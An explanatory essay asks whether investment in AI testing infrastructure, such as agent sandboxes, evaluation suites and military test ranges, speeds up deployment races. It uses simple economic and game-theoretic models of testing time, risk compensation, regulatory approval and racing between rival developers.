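# Does building better AI testing infrastructure speed up deployment races?

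## What is AI testing infrastructure, and what would it mean for it to speed up a race?

AI testing infrastructure is the equipment, software, data, staff and procedures that stay in place from one test of an AI system to the next. It includes software that cuts an AI model off from the internet while testers probe it, banks of tasks with rules for scoring the answers, and the open ground where armies fly new drones. Governments and AI companies pay for it largely on the promise that it makes AI safer. Many of them also expect it to bring AI into use sooner, and some critics fear that faster deployment will offset the safety gains.

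In an early American proposal, *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, Huang (2022) urged the United States to build a testbed for the AI that federal agencies buy. A testbed is a facility where specialists rigorously evaluate one type of technology. Huang wanted it to catch systems that were insecure or failed in unfamiliar conditions, and to help a federal AI centre speed up adoption across government. Huang treated these aims as complementary. Whether they are depends a good deal on what "testing" and "faster" mean.

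### What the money buys

A sandbox is a test environment with no open route to the outside, where an AI model can act without real effects. The need for sandboxes grew with agents, which are AI models that run code, use tools and work through tasks with many steps. To find out whether an agent can break into a server, testers have to let it try, preferably on a server where a break-in would do no harm.

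A current example is Inspect, free software that the UK AI Security Institute, a taxpayer-funded government body, provides for testing advanced models. The institute's paper *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands inside to be executed. Testers choose which tools the model may use, how firmly the sandbox separates it from the host machine, and how much of the network it can reach, since some tests need internet access. The institute's US counterpart and the independent testing groups METR and Apollo Research have adopted parts of the toolkit.

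In regulation, a "sandbox" is a scheme in which a regulator lets firms try a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Unlike an engineer's sandbox, which keeps an AI model away from the outside world, a regulatory sandbox may let a product reach real customers.

An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks and scoring rules that testers run on an AI model to measure its abilities or behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations alongside Inspect. Public tasks are weaker tests because developers can train their models on them. One source in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) suspects this when every model scores 95%. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, unveiled a platform in July 2026 that grades models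 on data the agency doesn't release.

Hard tests are also expensive. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that the company would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 to learn of each flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Taxpayers fund the British and American suites, while AI companies pay for their own.

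A test range is a physical or simulated site where people try weapons or vehicles under realistic conditions. On 7 August 2026 the US Army opened its ranges to private companies that develop missiles, drones and other weapons, and promised access within 30 days of a request (Toropin, 2026, *Army opens test ranges to small companies to try to get weapons*). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the existing wait was up to 12 to 18 months. The Army wants to speed up both development and testing (Sampson, 2026, *Army opens test ranges to private industry*), and by October the Air Force had joined the effort (Seck, 2026, *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges*). Britain's Ministry of Defence opened a large drone testing centre in June (Singsit, 2026, *UK MoD opens Europe’s largest drone testing centre in Swindon*). Governments own these military sites, so taxpayers pay their fixed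 costs. Driscoll wants companies to put their own money into the weapons, and has promised Army purchases in return.

### Gates and tools

A testing gate is a rule that forbids releasing or fielding a system until it has passed a test. Engineers also test systems to find and fix what is broken, which doesn't require such a rule.

American weapons testers have separate names for the two jobs. Developmental testing gives designers feedback before initial production, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Operational testing checks whether the weapon is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before full-rate production or deployment. Developmental testing is mostly a tool, while operational testing comes just before a large decision and works more like a gate, although the people who decide can weigh a poor result against other things.

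Gates in AI tend not to be binding. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, an internal safety group can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership, which gains from the release, makes the final decision. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, but it is voluntary, so a developer can decline the tests and face no gate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026).

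AI systems are also technically difficult to test because their makers keep changing them. A test passed in March is weak evidence about the version in use by June. Guidance from USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, calls for testing to continue after fielding.

A government can invest in testing tools while loosening its testing requirements. GAO notes that in November 2025 the US defence secretary ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure and, in the same memorandum, to reduce test oversight. Two months later the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers it meant to eliminate. It set up a board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. Its strategy also includes a project to accelerate AI-enabled simulation, which is a form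 of testing infrastructure. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "blowing up these barriers". Higher spending on test facilities is therefore not, by itself, evidence that systems face stricter tests before use.

### What makes it a race

A deployment race is competition in which each party gains by releasing before its rivals and so has a reason to spend less time on safety. Much competition doesn't create that reason. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as developers or states rushing out AI for advantage, which increases the risk that they release unsafe and error-prone systems.

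The Department of War told its commanders that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not quite do what people intend). It wants the armed forces to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

Pressure to cut corners falls unevenly on competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development, and those who were behind tended more towards Unsafe. They also responded to their opponent's last move. Players in a laboratory game have no customers or lawyers, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about companies. The direction is plausible, though a mathematical model of rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that it depends on how bitter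 the rivalry is and how close the rivals are. In that model, the trailing state gambles on a risky technology when the rivalry is bitter and it is close behind the leader. When the rivalry is milder, or the trailing state is much weaker, it holds off unless it catches up. Bitter rivals in a close race are therefore the most likely to abandon a slow test, and a quick one might be most useful to them.

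### Four meanings of "speeding up"

People who say that testing speeds up a race may have any of these in mind:

- **Less time to release per system.** Time to release is the time between a system being technically ready and its being put into use; for weapons the usual term is time to fielding.
- **More releases a year.** A developer can raise this number even if each release takes as long as before, by working on several at once.
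- **More capable systems released.** Good tests might persuade a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have shelved.
- **More total harm.** This is not speed at all, but it is the reason for worrying about speed.

Shorter waits for testing, faster fielding and more frequent releases are easy to confuse. The Army's 30-day promise concerns the wait for a test range. Shortening that wait gets a weapon fielded sooner only if the wait was delaying it, and contracting can still hold up a drone for a year. OpenAI is a case of more frequent releases. After the company found that it could improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, it built automated evaluations to keep up. Outsiders can't observe whether OpenAI would have slowed down or tested less without those evaluations.

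The release date can also be misleading. A frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, may use a model internally before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This internal deployment can cause harm before any public release.

An invented example shows that the four measures need not change together. Suppose a company releases two models a year, each after 12 weeks of testing. Residual risk, the expected harm from faults that remain at release, is 10 units per model. The company then buys better infrastructure and uses it to test either faster or more deeply.

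| | Old tests | Quicker tests | Deeper tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks from ready to released | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Releases a year | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Capability of the best model released | level 1 | level 1 | level 2 |
| Residual risk per release | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Expected harm from a year's releases | 20 | 25 | 14 |

With quicker tests, every single model is twice as safe as before and the year's harm still goes up by a quarter. With deeper tests, the company takes longer over each model and releases a stronger one, having found and fixed the faults that would have kept it on the shelf, and harm falls. The arithmetic is simple: expected harm is the number of releases multiplied by the average residual risk, so it rises whenever releases grow by a larger factor than residual risk shrinks. Here releases grew 2.5-fold and risk only halved. At four releases a year the company would have broken even.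 (The sum assumes that each release adds its own harm. A new model that drives a more dangerous one out of use would pull the total down.)

If a study measured only weeks to release, the quicker tests would count as an acceleration and the deeper tests as a delay, and the results would not show that the delayed model was more capable. Both kinds of test would count as improvements in a study that measured faults per model.

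### Does testing make haste safe, or make it possible?

People who argue for better testing infrastructure assume that the pressure to deploy AI quickly comes from markets, wars and rivals rather than from testing. Huang took it as given that every sector would continue to adopt AI. If they are right, the realistic alternative to fast testing is fast release with less testing, and finding faults early reduces the number that reach deployed systems.

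GAO makes the more ambitious claim that good testing produces speed as well as quality. It had found that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing in repeated cycles. They involve testers from the start, ask users for feedback throughout, and try out changes on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the product. Most big Pentagon programmes run under policies that largely lack these practices. Testing there is "reactive" because it exposes faults late, after managers have promised a schedule based on optimistic assumptions. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted seven in full and five in part. But GAO only compared policies and programme documents with what those companies do, which doesn't show that weapons tested this way have fewer faults in use.

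Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that testing allows hasty deployment. They say AI developers and AI safety organisations have replaced proper safety engineering with broad "capability evaluations", which makes it easier for AI to enter military use. They compare this with aviation, where a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, not vehicles in general. In their view, a model's score on generic puzzles doesn't show whether it can choose targets well, but an official responsible for risk may take the score as assurance and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

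That is an argument against bad tests. Khlaaf and West want more demanding, application-specific testing. They support their argument with reasoning and institutional history, but don't count the systems that officials would otherwise have refused. The harder claim, that even good testing speeds up a race, requires a different mechanism. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes one from a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues. In this mechanism, called risk compensation, competitors may respond to a safety advance by releasing riskier, more capable systems. The model covers safety advances in general, and better testing is only one possible source of them.

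Whether a test speeds up deployment depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released on the same day anyway, the test can only help remove faults. If doubt was delaying the release, a test that settles the doubt brings the release forward, and a better test does so more effectively. The same evaluation suite could only help remove faults at a company that has fallen behind and will ship regardless, but speed up deployment at a ministry that is waiting for a certificate.

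## How can a better test either shorten or lengthen the time to release?

A better test finds more faults in each week of testing, so a developer can finish sooner and release earlier. But it also makes each week of testing more worthwhile, so a developer who used to think testing pointless may start doing it and release later. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the test was to begin with, and a small invented model shows the point at which one overtakes the other.

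### When to stop testing

Suppose a developer has a finished system and must decide for how many weeks, t, to test it. If the developer released it untested, the expected harm would be A. Testing finds faults, the developer repairs them at once, and after t weeks the expected harm from the faults that remain is A·exp(−kt), which means that it shrinks by the same proportion every week. The letter k stands for the quality of the test. Each week of delay costs the developer c in wages and lost sales, in the same units as the harm. The developer wants the smallest possible total of

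A·exp(−kt) + ct

The solution comes from comparing one more week of testing with its price. Testing removes harm at a weekly rate of k times whatever harm is left. The developer carries on while that rate is above c, and stops when the remaining harm has fallen to c/k. Getting there takes

t = ln(kA/c) / k

weeks, where ln is the natural logarithm. If kA is no higher than c, even the start of testing costs at least as much as it saves, and the developer releases at once.

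With A = 100 and c = 1, the results are:

| Test quality, k | Share of remaining harm removed in a week | Weeks of testing | Residual risk at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 35 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 63% | 4.6 | 1 |

Doubling the quality of the worst test delays release by 35 weeks, because testing becomes worth doing. Improving a decent test fivefold, from a k of 0.2 to 1, brings release forward by ten weeks. The direction depends on kA/c, which is the harm that testing removes per week at the very start, divided by the cost of a week. A better test lengthens testing while this ratio is below e, about 2.7, and shortens it above that. In this example, testing time peaks at 37 weeks, when k is 0.027. Residual risk falls as the test improves, whether testing gets longer or shorter.

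Infrastructure can also make testing cheaper without making it more revealing. This lowers c, which always leads to longer testing and a safer release. A free set of tasks and a more revealing set can therefore have opposite effects on the release date, even if a government funds both under the same budget heading.

The model is a simplified version of one that software engineers have used for decades. Ruggeri and Soyer (2017), in *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing*, trace it to Okumoto and Goel, who in 1980 weighed the weekly cost of testing against the extra cost of repairing a fault after release. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) finds that not testing at all is the best policy when testing or delay costs too much. These models count the producer's own repair costs, which is reasonable for spreadsheet software but less so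 for a system that can injure third parties.

### Adding rivals

A rival raises c, the developer's loss from each week of delay. If c rises from 1 to 5 and the test stays at k = 0.2, the developer cuts testing from 15 weeks to 7, and residual risk rises from 5 to 25. A better test, with k = 1, brings the risk back to 5 and cuts testing further, to 3 weeks. Both changes contribute to the faster timetable, since rivalry alone would have cut testing to 7 weeks and the better test alone to 4.6. An observer who saw only the starting point and the end result would find the same risk per release with much less testing, and might wrongly attribute all of the reduction to the better test.

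Zeephongsekul and Chiera (1995) modelled the rival explicitly in *Optimal software release policy based on a two-person game of timing*, where two producers each choose when to release. Each producer's chance of a sale is low early on, when the software is unreliable, and at the end, when it is obsolete. The second producer to release can make a sale only if the first has failed to. Ruggeri and Soyer point out that this suits a market with a single customer better than one with many. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games* (2020) found faults in the original analysis and reworked its equilibria, so the set-up is more useful here than the exact solution.

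The term c also combines different reasons for hurrying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates them into impatience, danger that falls on other people, and the contest for the prize. Better tests don't change impatience or the size of the prize.

**More releases.** Shorter tests may let a developer release more often, and the year's risk is then the number of releases multiplied by c/k. In the extreme case testing is the only thing that limits the number of releases, and the developer starts testing a new system as soon as the last one is out:

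| | Calm market, old test | Rivalry, old test | Calm market, better test | Rivalry, better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and k | 1 and 0.2 | 5 and 0.2 | 1 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Weeks of testing | 15 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Residual risk per release | 5 | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| Releases a year | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 17.4 |
| Expected harm in a year | 17 | 188 | 11 | 87 |

In a calm market the better test cuts the risk of each release by 80% but the year's harm by only about a third, because extra releases offset much of the gain. As long as A and c stay the same, a better test can't increase the year's harm, because testing time never shrinks by as large a factor as residual risk does. Harm can rise only if something else changes along with the test. Perhaps rivals get the better test too and the cost of delay rises for everyone, or developers run several product lines at once because testing no longer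 delays them. The table shows that a better test combined with a fivefold rise in the cost of delay would leave each release as safe as before and multiply the year's harm by five.

**A fixed date.** Competition can also set the release date. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a rival as a limit on how late a leading AI developer may reach any given level of capability. The limit is a year, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the closest rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. If the developer in the small model must release after 4 weeks, a better test lowers the residual risk but does not change the timing. The residual risk is 92 with k = 0.02, 45 with k = 0.2, and 1.8 with k = 1.

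**Time for repairs.** So far the developer has repaired faults instantly. Suppose instead that repairs start after testing ends, and that removing each unit of harm takes a tenth of a week. If the developer accounts for this when choosing how long to test, release takes 24 weeks at k = 0.2 and 14 weeks at k = 1. The better test now saves about 40% of the time, compared with nearly 70% when repairs were instant. However good the test becomes, release can't come much sooner than ten weeks, because repairing everything takes that long.

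Repairs can even reverse the effect. If a rule fixes the test at four weeks, raising k from 0.2 to 1 delays release from about 9.5 weeks to 13.8, because the developer has more faults to repair. Weapons programmes are an obvious place to look for this. People there may well blame the test for a delay caused by faults that were already in the weapon.

### When somebody else has to approve

The hump disappears if the developer has to meet a fixed standard, because a better test then always shortens the time needed to meet it. Suppose a regulator forbids release until residual risk is down to 5. Reaching that level takes 150 weeks at k = 0.02, 15 weeks at k = 0.2 and 3 weeks at k = 1. With the best test, a developer in a calm market would voluntarily test for 4.6 weeks and get the risk down to 1, while a developer facing rivals would stop at 5. Under rivalry, every gain in test quality up to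 that point would have gone into earlier release.

Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, proves a similar contrast for a more general problem. A decision-maker watches a noisy stream of evidence about which of two options is better, loses a little with every moment of watching, and chooses when to stop. If the decision-maker stops at a fixed level of certainty, clearer evidence always speeds up the decision. If the decision-maker knows how clear the evidence is and adjusts to it, decisions are quick when the evidence is very poor or very good and slower in between, while accuracy improves steadily as the evidence gets clearer. Gonçalves compares this to students who hand in an exam early, some because they have finished and some because they are getting nowhere. An early release could likewise mean that the test is very good or that it is very poor.

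A three-year test would also lead many developers to give up, which the small model doesn't include. In the theory of approval as sequential testing, giving up is one of the two ways testing can end. The theory goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s worked out when to stop collecting evidence. Wald's statistician keeps a running estimate of the probability that a product is good, and continues testing until the estimate either rises to an upper limit, where the product is approved, or falls to a lower one, where it is rejected.

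Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, split this statistician into two people. A developer pays for the tests and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator decides on approval, gains if the product is good, loses if it is bad, and pays nothing for the evidence. The results are public, so the developer can't hide a bad one. How long testing lasts then depends on who has the upper hand:

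- If the developer can apply only once, and the evaluator must answer yes or no, the developer tests until the evaluator would just break even by approving, and applies at that moment.
- If the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, the standard for approval rises. Developers respond by abandoning doubtful products earlier, because success has become more expensive.
- If the evaluator can commit to a standard in advance, it chooses one between the two, to keep developers from giving up so soon.

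Infrastructure that makes testing cheaper can lead to more approvals or to safer approved products, depending on the arrangement between developer and evaluator. When the developer has more power, the approval standard doesn't change with the cost of research. Cheaper tests lead the developer to persist longer with doubtful products, and more of them are eventually approved, but the public is no surer than before that an approved product is good. When the evaluator commits to a standard in advance, it responds to cheaper research by setting a stricter one, which makes approved products safer.

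Henry and Ottaviani also find that strict evaluators do the most good when testing is cheap. If tests are free and waiting does no harm, an evaluator who commits to a standard avoids every mistake. If tests are expensive enough, society does better by leaving the developer in charge, because an evaluator who doesn't pay for research demands too much of it and good products are abandoned. Henry and Ottaviani count the developer's profit as part of society's gain, which not everyone would. On their account, a government that makes testing much cheaper weakens one of the best arguments against a demanding standard for release. The government could also pay part of the testing cost directly, an arrangement that *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) studies for a regulator that limits the chance of approving a product no better than the baseline.

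### Two assumptions that carry the result

In the small model, the developer knows k, the quality of its own test. Suppose instead that it believes k is 1 when the true value is 0.2. It tests for 4.6 weeks and releases, believing the residual risk is 1 when it is actually 40. Had it known the true quality, it would have tested for 15 weeks and released at a risk of 5. A test that looks better than it is therefore brings release forward by about ten weeks and makes it eight times as dangerous. This example quantifies the "veneer of safety" that worries Khlaaf and West.

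For advanced AI, k is close to a guess because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research, including testing, removes. In Gan's scenario, developers must halve the danger almost six times to keep a promised limit on risk, and they have 30 months to do it. If they put all their computing power into safety, this takes about 17 months at the assumed productivity. If safety work is only a little over half as productive as assumed, it takes all 30 months and leaves no computing power for development. These figures deserve little trust because the inputs are a forecasting group's judgements, but it is harder to dismiss the finding that the required time depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured.

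The model also assumes that the developer bears all of the harm. If it bears only a tenth, it gives delay ten times as much weight relative to harm. At k = 0.2 it then tests for 3.5 weeks and leaves a risk of 50, and at k = 1 it tests for 2.3 weeks and leaves 10. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models the extreme case, in which an unregulated firm earns the same from a harmful product as from a good one. The firm releases immediately and never withdraws. Better testing doesn't change that, but liability can, as can a regulator with the power to withhold approval or order the product off the market. The paper's model also allows people to keep learning after release, which makes some early releases sensible if withdrawal is really possible.

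In the small model, a bigger disaster makes developers wait longer, since doubling A always adds testing time once testing is worthwhile. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails in a winner-takes-all race. If a catastrophe would ruin the leader and the follower alike, holding back gives no protection from a rival's mistake, so the loss counts equally against going first and going second, and cancels out. Tan's result requires that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, and few markets are like that. Where it holds, a test that reveals a larger danger wouldn't delay release at all unless the law made developers pay for the damage or they had agreed to share the winnings.

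Of the two assumptions, the one that the developer knows k matters more to anyone buying test infrastructure. If a developer bears only part of the harm it causes, it takes too much risk, but a truly better test still reduces that risk wherever the developer tests at all. But a developer that overrates its new test can do more harm than it did with the old one.

### Where A and c come from

The model holds A and c fixed while the test improves, but in practice a better test may change both. A convincing result can reassure buyers who were waiting, so each further week of delay loses the developer more sales. Developers can see from published scores how close their rivals are, which may calm them or make them hurry. They can also train a model on the tasks meant to test it, which may leave them with a more capable system (a larger A) and a test that no longer finds much.

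## Do competing developers spend safety gains on taking more risk?

Competing developers probably offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk. They could even end up in more danger than before, but only if they had been holding back more powerful systems out of fear, which a safety gain may lead them to release. A developer that already releases the most powerful system it can build has no riskier option, so the gain just makes it safer.

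Risk compensation of this kind is best known from driving. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) says the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing. According to Modeling Cooperation, extra risk-taking usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets but doesn't eliminate it.

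The testing-time model could not show developers spending safety gains on more risk, because its developer chose only how long to test a finished system. In the models below, developers also choose how powerful a system to release or how fast to build the next one.

### One developer without rivals

In Trammell's model, other people do all the safety work. They go first and do an amount S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The probability that the system causes no catastrophe, or "survival", is

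exp(−C/S)

so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at zero. If all goes well it gets C + v, where v is how much better it considers life without the system than the catastrophe. It wants the largest possible value of

exp(−C/S) × (C + v)

One more unit of capability raises the second factor by a proportion of 1/(C + v) and cuts the first by a proportion of 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two proportions are equal, which happens at

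C = S − v

If S is smaller than v, the developer stays at C = 0, the most capable system that carries no risk. Otherwise, putting the chosen C back into the survival formula gives

exp(v/S − 1)

If v is positive, the chance of survival falls as S rises, so safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. If v is zero, the chance of survival is 37% regardless of how much safety work is done. Safety work would make a developer safer only if it considered life without AI worse than the catastrophe, and Trammell presumes that most developers don't.

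With v = 10, the model gives these results, first with no limit on capability and then with a ceiling of 30:

| Safety work, S | Capability, no ceiling | Survival | Capability, ceiling of 30 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 30 | 74% |
| 300 | 290 | 38% | 30 | 90% |

Safety work here means that each added unit of capability lowers the chance of survival by less. The developer responds by adding so much capability that the chance of survival ends up lower than before. This is reasonable by the developer's own standards, because its expected benefit nearly doubles, from 10 to 19, as S rises from 10 to 40. People who share the danger but not the benefit have reason to object.

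A ceiling on capability is the more realistic case, since at any given time extra capability eventually costs more than it brings in. As safety work increases, survival then falls until the developer reaches the ceiling, and rises afterwards. Safety work has to triple, from 20 to 60, to bring survival back to 61%, though by then the system is three times as capable.

On Trammell's account, early safety work on aeroplanes led to more crashes, because nobody would have used planes that crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. Airlines had almost no reason to respond by taking more risk, since even the most reckless flying would gain passengers little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket. A NASCAR driver, by contrast, can win a race by going slightly faster, and so still has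 much to gain from taking more risk.

The result doesn't depend on the exponential formula. When a reader questioned the shape of the survival curve, Trammell replied with another one, 1 − C²/S. With v at zero, the developer then chooses C = √(S/3), and survival is two-thirds whatever the value of S. The result comes from safety work making a bigger difference to powerful systems than to modest ones. A test that mainly finds faults in the most powerful systems should therefore lead developers to offset more of the safety gain by taking extra risk than a test that makes a modest system safer.

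If the developer has already chosen C when the safety work arrives, the whole gain goes toward improving the odds of survival. In practice, developers take time to respond, so a safety gain does some good until they adjust.

In a 2024 exchange, another reader objected that nobody in AI was showing much restraint, so there was little to relax. Trammell largely agreed and had no firm view on the size of the effect in AI, but expected it to grow if developers could one day build systems that offered enormous benefits at large risk. The objection would not apply to a company that holds back a finished model because it fears the model is dangerous.

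In the model, the developer knows S without running any tests. A real test can raise S, if people repair the faults it finds, or it can correct the developer's beliefs about S. Suppose S is 20 but the developer believes it is 40. It chooses a capability of 30, and survival is 22%. After an accurate test, it would choose a capability of 10, and survival would rise to 61%. If the developer instead believed S was 10, it would release nothing risky, and survival would be 100%. After the same test, it would go ahead, and survival would fall to 61%. Trammell therefore separates model evaluations from safety work, and is less worried about work that mainly informs people of the danger. In these examples, that view holds for overconfident developers but not for overcautious ones.

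Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a different and bleaker argument, based on a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk can't prevent the fall and only makes it happen from higher up, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They argue that AI safety measures would likewise be wrong if a serious failure is certain, if it will be worse the more powerful the AI is by then, and if the measures postpone it. They present this as a puzzle and argue that the obvious replies all face serious difficulties.

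The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain, which people who think safety can improve faster than danger grows will reject. The argument also fits testing poorly, because testers try to provoke the first failure themselves, in an isolated environment and at an early stage, when a failure would do less harm. If the isolation holds, they can learn from the failure without anyone being harmed.

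### Adding a competitor

When a developer has rivals, greater capability also takes customers or military advantage from them, so the developer has more reason to use a safety gain to increase capability. In the safety-performance tradeoff model of Trager, Bova and colleagues, each company picks a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can get at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so every company can be safer at the same performance or perform better at the same risk. According to Modeling Cooperation, competition can erode the safety benefit completely.

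Safety improvements reliably make companies safer when those companies have reached a performance boundary, where going further is prohibitively expensive. This is the same ceiling as in the single-developer model. Safety improvements may therefore do the most good among companies that care least about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. Companies that care somewhat about safety still have room to increase performance, and they may use all of a small safety improvement to do so. Only an improvement large enough to take them to the boundary is sure to make them safer.

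In some versions of the model, total risk ends up higher than before the breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation calls this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for determining who wins. Evaluation suites may often not meet the first condition, because a suite designed for today's models can be of little use on much stronger ones.

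Another assumption in the model is that everyone learns of the breakthrough and can use it. This is reasonable for free testing software but not for a private test bank, which gives one company an advantage over the others.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find such reversals more easily in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, their model of rival states. A state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. If the rivals aren't deploying their riskiest versions, making those versions safer helps less than expected, or does harm.

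*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example with two fairly mild rivals, one ahead of the other. If deploying the most powerful version of the technology carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, the two can settle into waiting, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. In a calculation that keeps the example's other settings, cutting the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Even a cut to 5% would leave the race's overall chance of disaster slightly above the original level of roughly 4%.

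The jump occurs partly because the model gives a state at most two versions to choose from until it has fully mastered the technology. Real armed forces can adjust more finely, by limiting where a system operates or how many they buy, so they would probably respond more gradually. States in the model also can't buy tests, and instead learn how to deploy safely by waiting for knowledge that arrives by chance.

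In this model, greater hostility between rivals either raises risk or leaves it unchanged. But bitter rivals are more likely to deploy their most powerful versions regardless, and in that case making those versions safer reduces the danger. Better testing is therefore more likely to backfire between rivals who still show some restraint that they could give up.

Cheaper inputs can have a similar effect. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying a system that does what people intend rather than an equally capable one that doesn't. Competitors in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance, which wins the contest, and safety. Cheaper computing power makes everyone safer if the tax is small, but less safe if extra performance makes a system much harder to keep safe, because safety then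 can't keep up with performance.

A government that gives every developer cheap computing power "for testing" could therefore cause harm if developers can also use it for training. Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because a competitor that is sure to win can be careful without losing. Their model treats safety as one quantity that developers buy and doesn't distinguish finding a fault from repairing it.

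### Racing or pacing

These models mostly concern how far developers will go. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how fast they will go, and whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government making them. Each firm can change its speed at any time, to anything from zero to one. A safety threshold, which represents what people know about making AI safe, advances by itself at a speed g between zero and one. The firms face a continuing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

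Firms that race go at full speed forever. Firms that pace stay level with the threshold once they reach it, and if they are somewhat above it they stop and wait. Which of these can last depends on the size of the hazard. Suppose it is a flat rate h whenever the firms are above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own speed and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and costs h in danger, so pacing pays at least as well when

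h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

This is the lower cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. Below it, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without slowing its rival's. Above the upper cutoff, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival raced on, so permanent racing breaks down. Between the cutoffs, the firms may end up pacing or racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

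Take α = 30% a year, β = 20% and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then a hazard of 5% a year and one of 15%. If safety knowledge advances faster, at g = 0.8, they drop to 2% and 6%:

| Hazard above the threshold | Slower safety progress (g = 0.5) | Faster safety progress (g = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | racing only | racing only |
| 4% a year | racing only | either |
| 8% a year | either | pacing only |
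| 20% a year | pacing only | pacing only |

Firms keep racing when danger is low and pace when it is high. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that follow the threshold then give up little speed. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress never discourages pacing for a broad class of hazards that grow as firms get further ahead of safety.

Their model doesn't include testing, but one can infer from it that two kinds of testing may have opposite effects on whether firms can pace. Testing that removes faults from systems beyond the threshold lowers h. If it cuts the hazard from 8% to 4% a year while g stays at 0.5, the firms can no longer pace. The chance of a disaster within ten years would then fall from 55% to 33% if they had already been racing, but rise from zero to 33% if they had been pacing. Testing that teaches people how to build safe systems raises g instead,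 and at a hazard of 4%, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would make pacing possible. One test may well do both. An evaluation that finds a fault in a current model lowers the hazard if the developer only patches it, and speeds up safety progress if researchers work out why the fault arose.

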